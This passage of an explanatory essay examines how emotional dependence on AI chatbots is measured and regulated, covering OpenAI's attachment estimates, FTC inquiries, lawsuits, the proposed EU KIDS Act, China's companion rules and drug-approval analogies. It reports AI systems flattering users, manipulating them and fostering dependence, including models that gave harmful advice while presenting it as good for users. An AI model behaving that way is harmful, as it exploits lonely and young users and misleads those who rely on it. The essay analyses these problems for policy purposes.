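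The 1.2 million depends on where OpenAI drew the line between fondness and attachment. A developer can move such a line by changing the score at which a classifier flags someone, by rewording the definition, or by counting "unsure" as yes. If p is the true share of attached users, r the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

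q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

As an invented example, suppose that 800,000 of 800 million users are attached, so p is 0.1%.

| Where the line is | Attached users caught (r) | Others flagged by mistake (f) | Users flagged | Share of all users (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 0.5 million | 0.06% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.07% | 1.2 million | 0.15% |
| Lenient | 95% | 0.5% | 4.8 million | 0.59% |

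The total rises tenfold from the strict line to the lenient one, although the number of attached people stays the same. Someone who knew r and f could calculate the true share, p = (q − f)/(r − f). OpenAI published neither with its estimate, but it warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on figures for such rare conversations, and that its estimates might change materially.

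OpenAI also estimated that a model update had cut the number of replies in recent traffic that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%. In a separate comparison using difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Both results measure what ChatGPT writes. The company did not give attachment figures from before and after the update, which would have indicated more directly whether users were better off.

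OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15% figure since, and comparable figures from other companies are hard to find. OpenAI later described a system for recognising risks that emerge over time, but it had limited the work to self-harm and harm to others. The Justice Department's filing of October 2026 gives newer figures for Character.AI, including 12 million monthly users, but these measure use, not attachment.

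### What conversation logs leave out

The two studies of March 2025 found opposite patterns for voice, which shows how records of ordinary use can mislead about what causes emotional conversation. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as written ones. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the written conversations were generally more emotional. A likely explanation is that people who already want to talk about their feelings tend to choose voice, although the trial's assigned topics also made its conversations unlike ordinary ones.

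Phang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they followed ChatGPT power users for about three months. Emotional use stayed steady or declined for most of them but kept rising for a few. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or something had happened in those people's lives.

A company's logs also can't show what happened to people who left. One person may stop using a chatbot because it upset them and another because they have made friends, and in both cases the log ends. Phang and colleagues calculated trends only for people who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, so anyone who quit early is missing. In the trial, about 61% of recruits did not finish, and their loneliness at the end of the month is unknown.

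Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI published the wording of its classifiers, so other researchers can run them on conversations that users donate, but they cannot draw a new sample from ChatGPT's traffic without the company's help. To protect privacy, the study of 3 million conversations stored the labels but not the text, so even the researchers could not tell from its data which labels were wrong. An auditor with access to conversations could estimate r and f by having clinicians label a random sample without seeing the classifier's answers.

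Surveys provide figures without a company's cooperation. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. This group is broader than people attached to a chatbot, so the figure cannot be used to check OpenAI's estimate.

### What American authorities have asked for

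The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not the maker of Replika. The FTC asked how the companies evaluated their chatbots' safety as companions, limited harm to children and teenagers, and told users and parents about the risks.

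The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The FTC may therefore have had their answers for about a year, and it could have learned a great deal from them. It does not appear to have published a report on the answers, and the public has learned little from the inquiry beyond the questions.

In October 2026 the FTC went further and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes the agency confirming that it was looking for possible consumer protection violations. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Emotional dependence could come up under several of those topics, but the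 documents remain confidential, and nothing made public so far shows that the agency asked about it.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026, requires operators to report regularly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, with the first reports due in July 2027. Operators will have to report how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

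The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in distress, the service gained users, or the chatbot made referrals more readily. The law does not require operators to report how many users show signs of dependence or how many hours users spend with a chatbot. OpenAI has already published more about attachment than the law requires.

Other states may ask companies to report more. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and recommends transparency over bans and age checks. She also warns that differing state rules would make compliance harder. If states' reporting rules defined attachment differently, the resulting figures could not be compared.

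### What lawsuits have brought out

SB 243 also lets individuals sue operators (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Lawsuits can be a good source of internal documents because each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. Families have brought many suits over users' deaths, so lawsuits might seem the most likely way to learn what companies knew.

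So far the suits have produced more allegations than documents. *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (Associated Press, 2025) covers suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

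Eight states sued OpenAI in the same month, alleging that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. If these cases reach trial, internal records on sycophancy and reliance could become public. For now, the fullest accounts of what OpenAI's staff knew in April 2025 are the company's own and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's, which is based on interviews.

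Cases can also end before any documents become public. Mills counts five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms that were settled. A settlement compensates the family, but usually no court then examines the evidence in public.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is another obstacle because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company. Its parent company filed on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smalley reports that at least seven families had sued it by then.

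The bankruptcy has nevertheless revealed some information, including the figure of two hours a day, and put users' conversations up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that an anonymous bidder has offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its consumer data, including chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. Forty-two attorneys general have objected. As of 2 December, the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale involving user data.

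Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data. Both questions concern the company's past conduct, so the court should be able to find the answers in the company's files without any interpretability research.

The chats would be valuable evidence about how people come to depend on companion chatbots. But many users wrote them believing they were private. The Justice Department's filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot that called itself "a safe, confidential space", while the company's policy allowed it to transfer personal data in a sale. Regulators who want more disclosure about emotional effects should therefore ask for totals, error rates and supervised access for researchers before asking for transcripts.

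### Secret, unmeasured or inexplicable

Companies keep secret much of what outsiders don't know about these effects, and they could disclose it without understanding their models any better. OpenAI could publish the error rates behind its 0.15% estimate, repeat the estimate each quarter with the same definition, and report how it changes after each update. Companies could also release their answers to the FTC, with trade secrets removed.

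The companies don't know some other facts either, because nobody has collected them. Disclosure would not show whether ChatGPT made its attached users lonelier, or how people fared after they left. Finding out would take something like the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, but with ChatGPT's own users and a follow-up of those who stopped using it. Phang and colleagues reasonably argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, and OpenAI could meet that condition by asking for volunteers.

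The model's complexity matters most for the narrower question of why it wrote a particular sentence to a particular person. A family that has lost a child may badly want to know, and no company can fully tell them. But the plaintiffs' claim about GPT-4o depends on whether OpenAI's staff had warned that it was dangerous and whether managers released it anyway. Emails and test results could settle both questions.

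## European and Chinese rules against emotional dependence

The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI concern harm that has already happened, whereas a law the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026 would make companies assess the danger before children use a chatbot. The stated purpose of the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is to protect minors from "risky digital services and AI systems". Article 14 would require providers of chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The EU's AI Act already bans some kinds of manipulation, and China's rules on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026.

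The KIDS Act is still a proposal. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the public could comment until 26 November 2026, and the Commission will send a summary of the comments to the European Parliament and the Council, which can change the text.

### What Article 14 requires

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 of the proposed act is narrower than her statement. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, points out that it does not ban emotional tone, humanlike manner or closeness as such. A chatbot may be friendly to a child unless it simulates a relationship in a way likely to make the child dependent.

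The article contains several other duties, and most of them are easier to check:

| Duty | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|
| Avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency | Conversations, and studies of young users over time |
| By default, do not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations | The settings, and the full text that the model receives |
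| Inside a social network, video service or game, do not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it | The app's screens |
| Let parents enable and control access | The parental tools |
| Assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards | The assessment, and later records of use |

None of these duties requires anyone to explain the model's computations. Checking the memory rule, for example, mostly means checking whether the text the model receives today includes yesterday's conversation. Compliance would be harder to check if a company also trained its model on children's chats, because nobody can tell from the weights what a model has retained about one child, though it is unclear whether the rule would cover such training.

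The duties apply to companion apps and to general chatbots that meet the law's definitions, unless the provider has established that the user is an adult (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Small and very small companies would not have to monitor their chatbots after release.

Parental control may be the weakest of these protections. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) draws on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of those in this age group who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with these tools. A parent who does not know that a child confides in a chatbot is unlikely to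 notice that the child has come to depend on it.

### What a provider must predict

To comply with the duty on relationships, a provider has to predict how children will respond as well as how its model will behave. It must decide what counts as emotional dependency, estimate how often its design would cause it, and judge whether that is often enough to be "likely". Zarkos notes that the wording leaves open how regulators would apply the terms "emotional dependency" and "likely".

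The law's reach depends on how "likely" is read. Suppose that a million minors use a companion for a year and 2% of them become dependent, compared with 1% if they had used a plainer version. The companion's design has then made 10,000 more minors dependent. If "likely" applies to each child separately, the law would allow this companion, because any one child will probably not become dependent. If it applies to all the users together, the law would forbid almost any popular companion, because the design is practically certain to make at least one user dependent. A more workable reading is that a design is likely to create dependency if it raises the rate substantially above that of a plainer design. That reading would still need a threshold, but a company could test against it.

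The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 minors

The British trial of warm and cold chatbots had about 400 adults at each setting. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so a company would also need separate results for different ages. An ethics committee might well refuse to let a company randomly assign children to a chatbot that it suspects of causing dependence.

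Providers will therefore be tempted to use quicker measures. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026) with 284 pairs of adolescents and parents, which compared matched chatbot replies written in a relational or a more transparent style. The adolescents rated the relational style higher for closeness and trust. Those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer family relationships. The experiment shows that style changes a young person's first impression, which is useful to know before a release, but not that anyone becomes dependent. The adolescents' stress may also have come before their preference.

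A better explanation of how the model works would help only a little here. A developer might be able to predict that a new version will be more affectionate, but would still have to find out how months of that affection affect a 12-year-old.

The proposal partly deals with this uncertainty by making companies responsible for it. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saying that the law is "reversing the burden of proof". A company could not defend itself by saying that nobody understands why its chatbot behaves as it does. LaCasse reports that very large platforms would have to submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products, and could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

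It is less certain that a mid-sized companion app would be audited. LaCasse describes these provisions as applying to the largest platforms, whereas Galissaire writes that AI companions would come under the AI Act's system of supervision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomes the proposal in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) but wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified. That seems right, because a provider that assesses itself can choose both how to define dependency and how to test for it.

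### A companion that missed a child

Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells an AI companion about feeling lonely. The next day the companion recalls this, says it missed the child and promises never to go away. Whenever the child complains of being misunderstood, the companion suggests another chat. No single message is obviously harmful, and a kind aunt might say most of them. Over weeks or months, though, the child may come to rely on the companion for support and see less of other people.

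Suppose that one in 50 of an AI companion's replies to a child says that it missed the child. A filter that checks each reply for forbidden content would not flag these replies. An auditor who read ten replies at random would have an 18% chance of seeing one, and no particular reason to object to it. A child who gets 40 replies an evening would read about 24 of them a month.

The memory rule would stop part of this. The companion could not mention yesterday's loneliness unless an exception applied, and Roeingh says there is one for safety. The exception is necessary because a companion that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss the danger the next day. But loneliness is itself a mild warning sign, so a provider might argue that remembering it is a safety measure too. Even without remembering anything, the companion could tell every child who opened the app that it had missed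 them. Since memory made little difference to attachment in the British trial, the duty on relationships would probably have to provide most of the protection.

An inspector could start by testing for the pattern with a simulated child who returns every evening for a month. The inspector could count how often the companion objects to a goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or discourages the child from seeing friends. Roeingh gives these as signs of attachment turning into reliance. The inspector could also count how often the companion suggests talking to a parent. These counts would show whether the companion simulates a relationship, and the same test could be used to compare it with other products.

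It would not show the effect on real children. For that, the provider would need to ask young users and their parents about friendships, sleep and distress, before they start and some months later. Simple measures of use are not enough. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, but so did 45% of those who used general-purpose AI, and Galissaire warns against reading this result as addiction. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers, but this could be because unhappy teenagers seek out companions.

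### Whether the law should address training

Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address training. Consistently empathic and agreeable replies can make a bot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one, and such replies may come from how developers train and reward the model. The article could therefore fail to cover the process that causes the harm it is meant to prevent.

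The best reply is that the article covers "system behaviours" whatever their cause. If a companion makes children dependent, its provider has to stop that, whether the cause is a reward for users' approval, a line in the system prompt or love stories in the training text. The provider is better placed than the legislature to find the cause, and it can often fix the problem without finding it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update by going back to an earlier version. A ban on one training method also might not cover the next one. If the law had forbidden training on thumbs-up ratings, a company could have trained on how often users return, which might be worse.

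Many companion apps run on a model that another company trained. The app's provider cannot retrain the model and may never see the training records, but it can rewrite its system prompt, filter replies or buy a different model. A legal duty also gives the provider a reason to ask the developer for evidence before buying a model. Such a provider can comply with the duty, although doing so may be expensive.

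The reply is weaker on timing. A duty to avoid an outcome works well when the outcome appears quickly, as when a toaster catches fire. Dependence may take months to develop, so by the time a company measures it, many children may already be dependent. A rule about training could take effect earlier. Regulators could get much of that benefit by requiring the developer to list the reward signals in its risk assessment and state whether any favor longer conversations or more frequent visits. The developer already has this information because its engineers chose the signals, and it can provide it without knowing how the signals changed the weights.

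### Objective or effect

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Roeingh comments that the Act was not designed for relationships between people and chatbots, and Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing EU rules on AI companions are insufficient.

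Article 5 contains two relevant prohibitions. The first covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

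The word "or" means that a regulator needs to prove only the objective or the effect, not both. An email in which a manager asks for a companion that children cannot leave could prove the objective. Without such an email, the regulator can try to prove the effect. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the provider need not have intended significant harm and that the harm may accumulate over time, as it can with emotional dependence.

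Opacity makes an objective hard to prove because perhaps no person had it. Staff who reward high ratings may sincerely want a helpful chatbot, and training may still produce one that encourages lonely users to depend on it. Their emails would then show good intentions. An investigator couldn't rely on the model's own account either, since Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' feedback and found that its explanations nearly always presented its harmful advice as good for the user. To identify the model's own objective, an investigator would need to know a good deal about its computations.

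To prove an effect, a regulator can compare people who used different versions of the chatbot. In the case of the lonely child, the second prohibition fits better, because it does not require a manipulative technique:

| What the regulator must show | In the lonely child's case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system exploits a vulnerability due to age | The companion relies on a child's readiness to believe that it missed them | Conversations, and a comparison of how children and adults react |
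| Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The child stays in to talk to it instead of seeing friends | Internal documents, or a comparison of children given different versions |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | The child's isolation damages their mental health | Clinical assessments over several months |

None of this evidence comes from inside the model, but it is still a lot to prove. The last two rows are difficult for the same reason as the prediction in Article 14, which is that children become isolated for many reasons. A company would probably also dispute whether a month of evenings at home is a significant harm. Zarkos's main argument for the KIDS Act is that a regulator would not have to meet all of these conditions first. It could act against a design that is likely to create dependency without showing that the design had distorted anyone's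 behaviour or significantly harmed them.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, summarises the first prohibition in a Tech Policy Press article as covering "purposefully manipulative techniques". If "purposefully" refers to a person's purpose, opacity again makes the rule harder to enforce, even though the next part of the test can be met by effect alone. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines take a broader view, accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. Courts have not yet settled whether the prohibition requires a person to have intended the manipulation.

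### Manipulation that nobody intended

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer a way to speak of purpose when no human had one. They propose that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Each part of this can apply to a program:

- There is an incentive if changing the person would have earned the system a higher reward in training.
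- The system acts intentionally if its behaviour looks as though it chose the behaviour for its effect on the person. It need not have conscious plans.
- It acts covertly if the person is unaware of how it is trying to change them.

Suppose a developer rewards an AI companion whenever a child returns the next day, which gives it an incentive to make children return. A tester could vary the situation and compare the companion's responses. If it tells only children who seem likely to leave that it missed them, and switches to another line when that one stops working, it is acting as though it wanted them back. If it says the same thing to everyone, including those who have already promised to return tomorrow, it may only be repeating a phrase common in the stories it learned from. The child hears the words in either case but probably does not know that the developer rewarded return visits.

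Assessing the first part of the definition requires the training records, but the second can be judged from behaviour. A tester does not need to find a plan in the model's activations, though finding one would strengthen the case. Like other black-box tests, this one can miss things, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that there are no reliable tools for measuring manipulation. They consider precautions justified because, without such tools, nobody can rule out that systems accidentally learn to manipulate people.

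Their definition doesn't require harm, so it would include a chatbot that covertly nudges a teenager to go to bed earlier. It also excludes much of what Article 14 covers. A companion chatbot that tells every user it missed them, with no incentive behind it, is not manipulative under this definition, yet a child could become just as dependent on it. A law against emotional dependence that required proof of manipulation would therefore be too narrow, even if everyone agreed on what manipulation meant. Intent is more useful for deciding how severely to punish a company, since one that set out to make children dependent deserves a harsher penalty than one that failed to notice they were becoming dependent.

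### China's rules

*China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (Sixth Tone, 2026) describes the country's first rules on AI companion services. They forbid providers to offer minors a virtual romantic partner or relative and limit how other chatbots may simulate emotional bonds. For minors, this is simpler than the European approach, because an inspector only needs to check whether a service offers a virtual boyfriend, not predict whether he will make a 15-year-old dependent. The weakness is that a provider need not label a companion as a partner or relative, and could present the one Roeingh imagines as a study helper.

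Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports that China's rules are meant to curb "emotional dependence" and links them to the government's worry about the low birth rate. That worry could affect what officials count as dependence. A contented adult who prefers a chatbot to dating is not necessarily dependent, but their choice conflicts with the government's wish for more births.

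The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 shows how it proposed to deal with dependence, although the final text may differ in places. It contained four main kinds of duty:

- Providers must not make it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce dependence.
- They must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene if someone shows extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, a human must take over the conversation.
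- They must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct anyone who wants to leave.
- They must carry out a safety assessment in certain cases, for example when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones, and submit it to the authorities.

The rule on design goals concerns intent, so it has the same weakness as the "objective" part of Article 5. A company could comply sincerely and still train a chatbot that makes people dependent. The break reminders and the rule on leaving are easy to check from outside, and an inspector could reuse the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps. But the two-hour threshold is crude, because someone who opens the app for ten minutes twenty times a day would never see a reminder.

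The Chinese draft's duty to assess each user is its most ambitious and differs most from the European proposal. It requires a provider to judge whether a particular user is becoming dependent now, whereas Article 14 concerns whether the provider's design is likely to make children dependent. A provider could assess a user without explaining why the chatbot is appealing, and could respond differently to the widower and the student described earlier, whose conversations began in the same way. But it would have to keep monitoring what people write. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) opens with a 27-year-old woman who lost her temper after someone bumped into her on the subway, and who neither called a friend nor messaged her boyfriend. If she turned to a chatbot that evening, her messages alone would not show whether she was using it for convenience or starting to withdraw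 from both of them. The provider would need weeks of her conversations, and probably her answers to some questions.

This monitoring also conflicts with the aim of Europe's memory rule. To detect growing dependence, a system has to compare today's conversation with earlier ones, so it must accumulate the kind of sensitive information that the Commission wants to limit. The monitoring and the rule can coexist if a separate system analyses the history and the chatbot never receives the result, except when a user is in danger. But the provider would still have a record of which users it considered emotionally dependent, and an unscrupulous provider could use it to sell them things.

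A classifier for dependence will also flag some users who aren't dependent. Suggesting a break to one of them does little harm, but calling a relative could do a great deal, so the provider should have better evidence before it uses stronger interventions. It could get that evidence by having clinicians interview samples of flagged and unflagged users, without examining the model's activations.

Little is known about how the Chinese authorities enforce these rules. They do not appear to have published how many services they have inspected, how often providers intervene, or how users fare afterwards. Companies may have removed virtual partners for minors, which would be fairly easy to confirm, but done little to assess dependence among adults. The safety assessments would be the obvious place to look for error rates and changes in users' wellbeing, but the draft did not require companies to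 publish them, only to submit them to the authorities.

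## Medicines approved without a known mechanism

Laws against emotional dependence would hold a company responsible for an effect whatever its cause. Drug regulators have long taken a similar approach. They approve a medicine when trials show that its benefits outweigh its risks, even if nobody knows how it works. If this is a sensible way to govern pills that change people's moods, then regulators do not always need to know why an effect occurs in order to govern it. How well this approach would work for chatbots depends on whether anyone can test them as thoroughly as pills.

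### Lithium

Doctors prescribe lithium, a metal ion, for bipolar disorder, in which people alternate between depression and mania. *An Oldie but Goodie* (Won and Kim, 2017) reports that studies and guidelines recommend it for both treating acute episodes and preventing new ones.

Researchers have many theories about how lithium works. Won and Kim believed that the mechanism was gradually becoming clear, and pointed to an enzyme that lithium inhibits. Eight years later, Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, reviewed its effects on neurotransmitters, the immune system, biological rhythms and much else, and concluded that nobody had fully explained its benefits. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* suggests several reasons why the mechanism is hard to find. Lithium may act through many pathways at once, and bipolar disorder may be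 several illnesses. Lithium also works at about a million times the concentration of drugs that bind to one specific receptor, so it affects many systems and its main effect is hard to separate from the rest. It is similarly hard to isolate what produces a warm reply among a language model's weights.

Doctors can know that lithium prevents mood episodes without knowing how. Suppose researchers randomly give 200 patients either lithium or a placebo, and 30 of the 100 on lithium relapse within a year, compared with 50 of the 100 on the placebo. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so lithium probably caused the difference, whatever the mechanism.

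### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London used lithium as an example in 2019, when he defended the use of AI systems in medicine that nobody can explain. He was answering critics who wanted such systems to justify their recommendations as a human expert would. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explanations are a good basis for trust when they rest on reliable knowledge of causes. Structural engineers have such knowledge, and can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it.
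2. Doctors often lack it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.
3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful trials are a better guide than plausible explanations.
4. Researchers can measure a system's accuracy and reliability without being able to explain it.
5. Preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will harm some patients.

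Doctors may use an unexplained system for any task on which tests have shown it reliable, and a blanket demand for explanations is unjustified.

London supports the third premise with cases in which acting on a plausible theory did harm. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of them were developing cancer and dying. A developer who blames users' attachment on a model's "loving" representation could make a similar mistake, unless someone checks what happens to users when the representation is weaker.

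The best-known counterexample is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a doctor who used the rating to decide whom to send home could have killed them. Critics conclude that people need to be able to inspect a model. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. He is right about the mistake, but somebody has to suspect a problem before testing for it, and a readable model makes that easier.

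He wants regulators to limit each system to specific uses, as they do with drugs, and to require trials that compare it with existing care on outcomes that matter to patients. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update, which measured whether users liked the model, would have fallen far short of that standard.

London was writing mainly about systems that diagnose or predict, where researchers can check the output against a right answer. His fourth premise is harder to apply to a chatbot that comforts people.

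### How a chatbot differs from a pill

A lithium pill made today contains the same ion as one made fifty years ago, so the old trials still apply. Trials of a chatbot may not apply for long, because its developer can change it overnight. Many apps also run on another company's general-purpose model, known as a foundation model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, notes in a briefing paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), that such models are "intended to change rapidly over time".

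Lithium also has a measurable dose. The gap between too little and too much is narrow, so doctors have to monitor patients' blood levels, as *Lithium, the gold standard drug for bipolar disorder* explains. There is no equivalent test for conversations with a chatbot. Time spent is a poor measure, because one person may spend twenty minutes asking for recipes and another may spend twenty minutes describing a divorce. In the British trial, researchers controlled a model's warmth precisely, but attachment peaked at moderate warmth instead of rising steadily.

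Each conversation is also different. If a tester distinguishes only 20 kinds of user message, a conversation with ten user messages can go 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, ways. At a million test conversations a day, trying them all would take 28,000 years. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an FDA discussion paper, according to which the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for testing a representative sample to be practical.

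The lack of an agreed outcome measure is a less clear-cut difference. At an FDA meeting in November 2025, one speaker pointed out that mental health lacks clear biomarkers, but bipolar disorder lacks them too. Psychiatrists broadly agree on what a manic episode is but not on when fondness for a chatbot becomes dependence, so a chatbot trial's result may depend on which questionnaire the researchers choose.

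Knowing a mechanism also helps to predict effects that nobody has tested. Doctors do not know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the blood, so they can predict that kidney disease will make an ordinary dose dangerous. A developer that found its model identifies gullible users and encourages their bad habits, as Williams and colleagues' models did, could predict harm among people unlike those in its trial. A developer without that knowledge has to test each group separately. Medicine often requires such testing anyway, but it is slow and expensive, and someone has to think of the right groups to test.

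### What the FDA would want from a therapy chatbot

Under American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A company therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but generally not to sell the same model as a friend. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text, speech or images.

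At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked outside advisers about an imaginary product, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records what evidence they wanted before approval:

- trials with better comparison groups than people on a waiting list
- participants who resemble real patients, with few exclusions
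- measures of how well people function in daily life, as well as scores on a standard depression questionnaire
- the rate at which the chatbot misses signs of danger
- testing in steps, starting under a clinician's supervision.

The comparison group matters because people on a waiting list receive nothing. Suppose a depression score falls by 6 points with the chatbot, 2 points on the waiting list and 5 points with a self-help booklet. The chatbot's advantage is 4 points over the waiting list but only 1 point over the booklet.

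None of the evidence on this list comes from inside the model. The advisers worried about dependence and wanted companies to watch for overuse after approval. But heavy use is hard to interpret, because a patient who opens a therapy app every night may be following the treatment or becoming dependent on it. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) acknowledges that the relationship between engagement, symptoms and outcomes may not be well understood. The advisers were more worried about versions sold without a prescription, and wanted separate, large trials before children or adolescents used such a product.

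The speakers disagreed about how much evidence exists. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth said his team's chatbot, Therabot, had produced strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms in a randomised trial. Brooke Trainum, speaking for the APA, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment.

In August 2026 the FDA published its discussion paper, which suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A company would first run standard tests of the finished product's knowledge and safety, and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies seek approval, lists five ways to do the second part. They differ greatly in what they could reveal about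 dependence:

| Method | Could it detect growing dependence? |
|---|---|
| Run the chatbot on past patients' data | No, because those patients never see its replies |
| Run it alongside real care without using its output | No, for the same reason |
| Have trained actors talk to it | No, though it might reveal flattery or pressure |
| Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Only if the conversations show signs of it |
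| Follow patients who use it | Yes, if the study lasts long enough and measures it |

According to Innolitics, the FDA might not require the last method in every case. That could be reasonable for software that summarises X-rays, but a therapy chatbot approved without such a study could keep patients talking for months without anyone knowing whether they were getting better.

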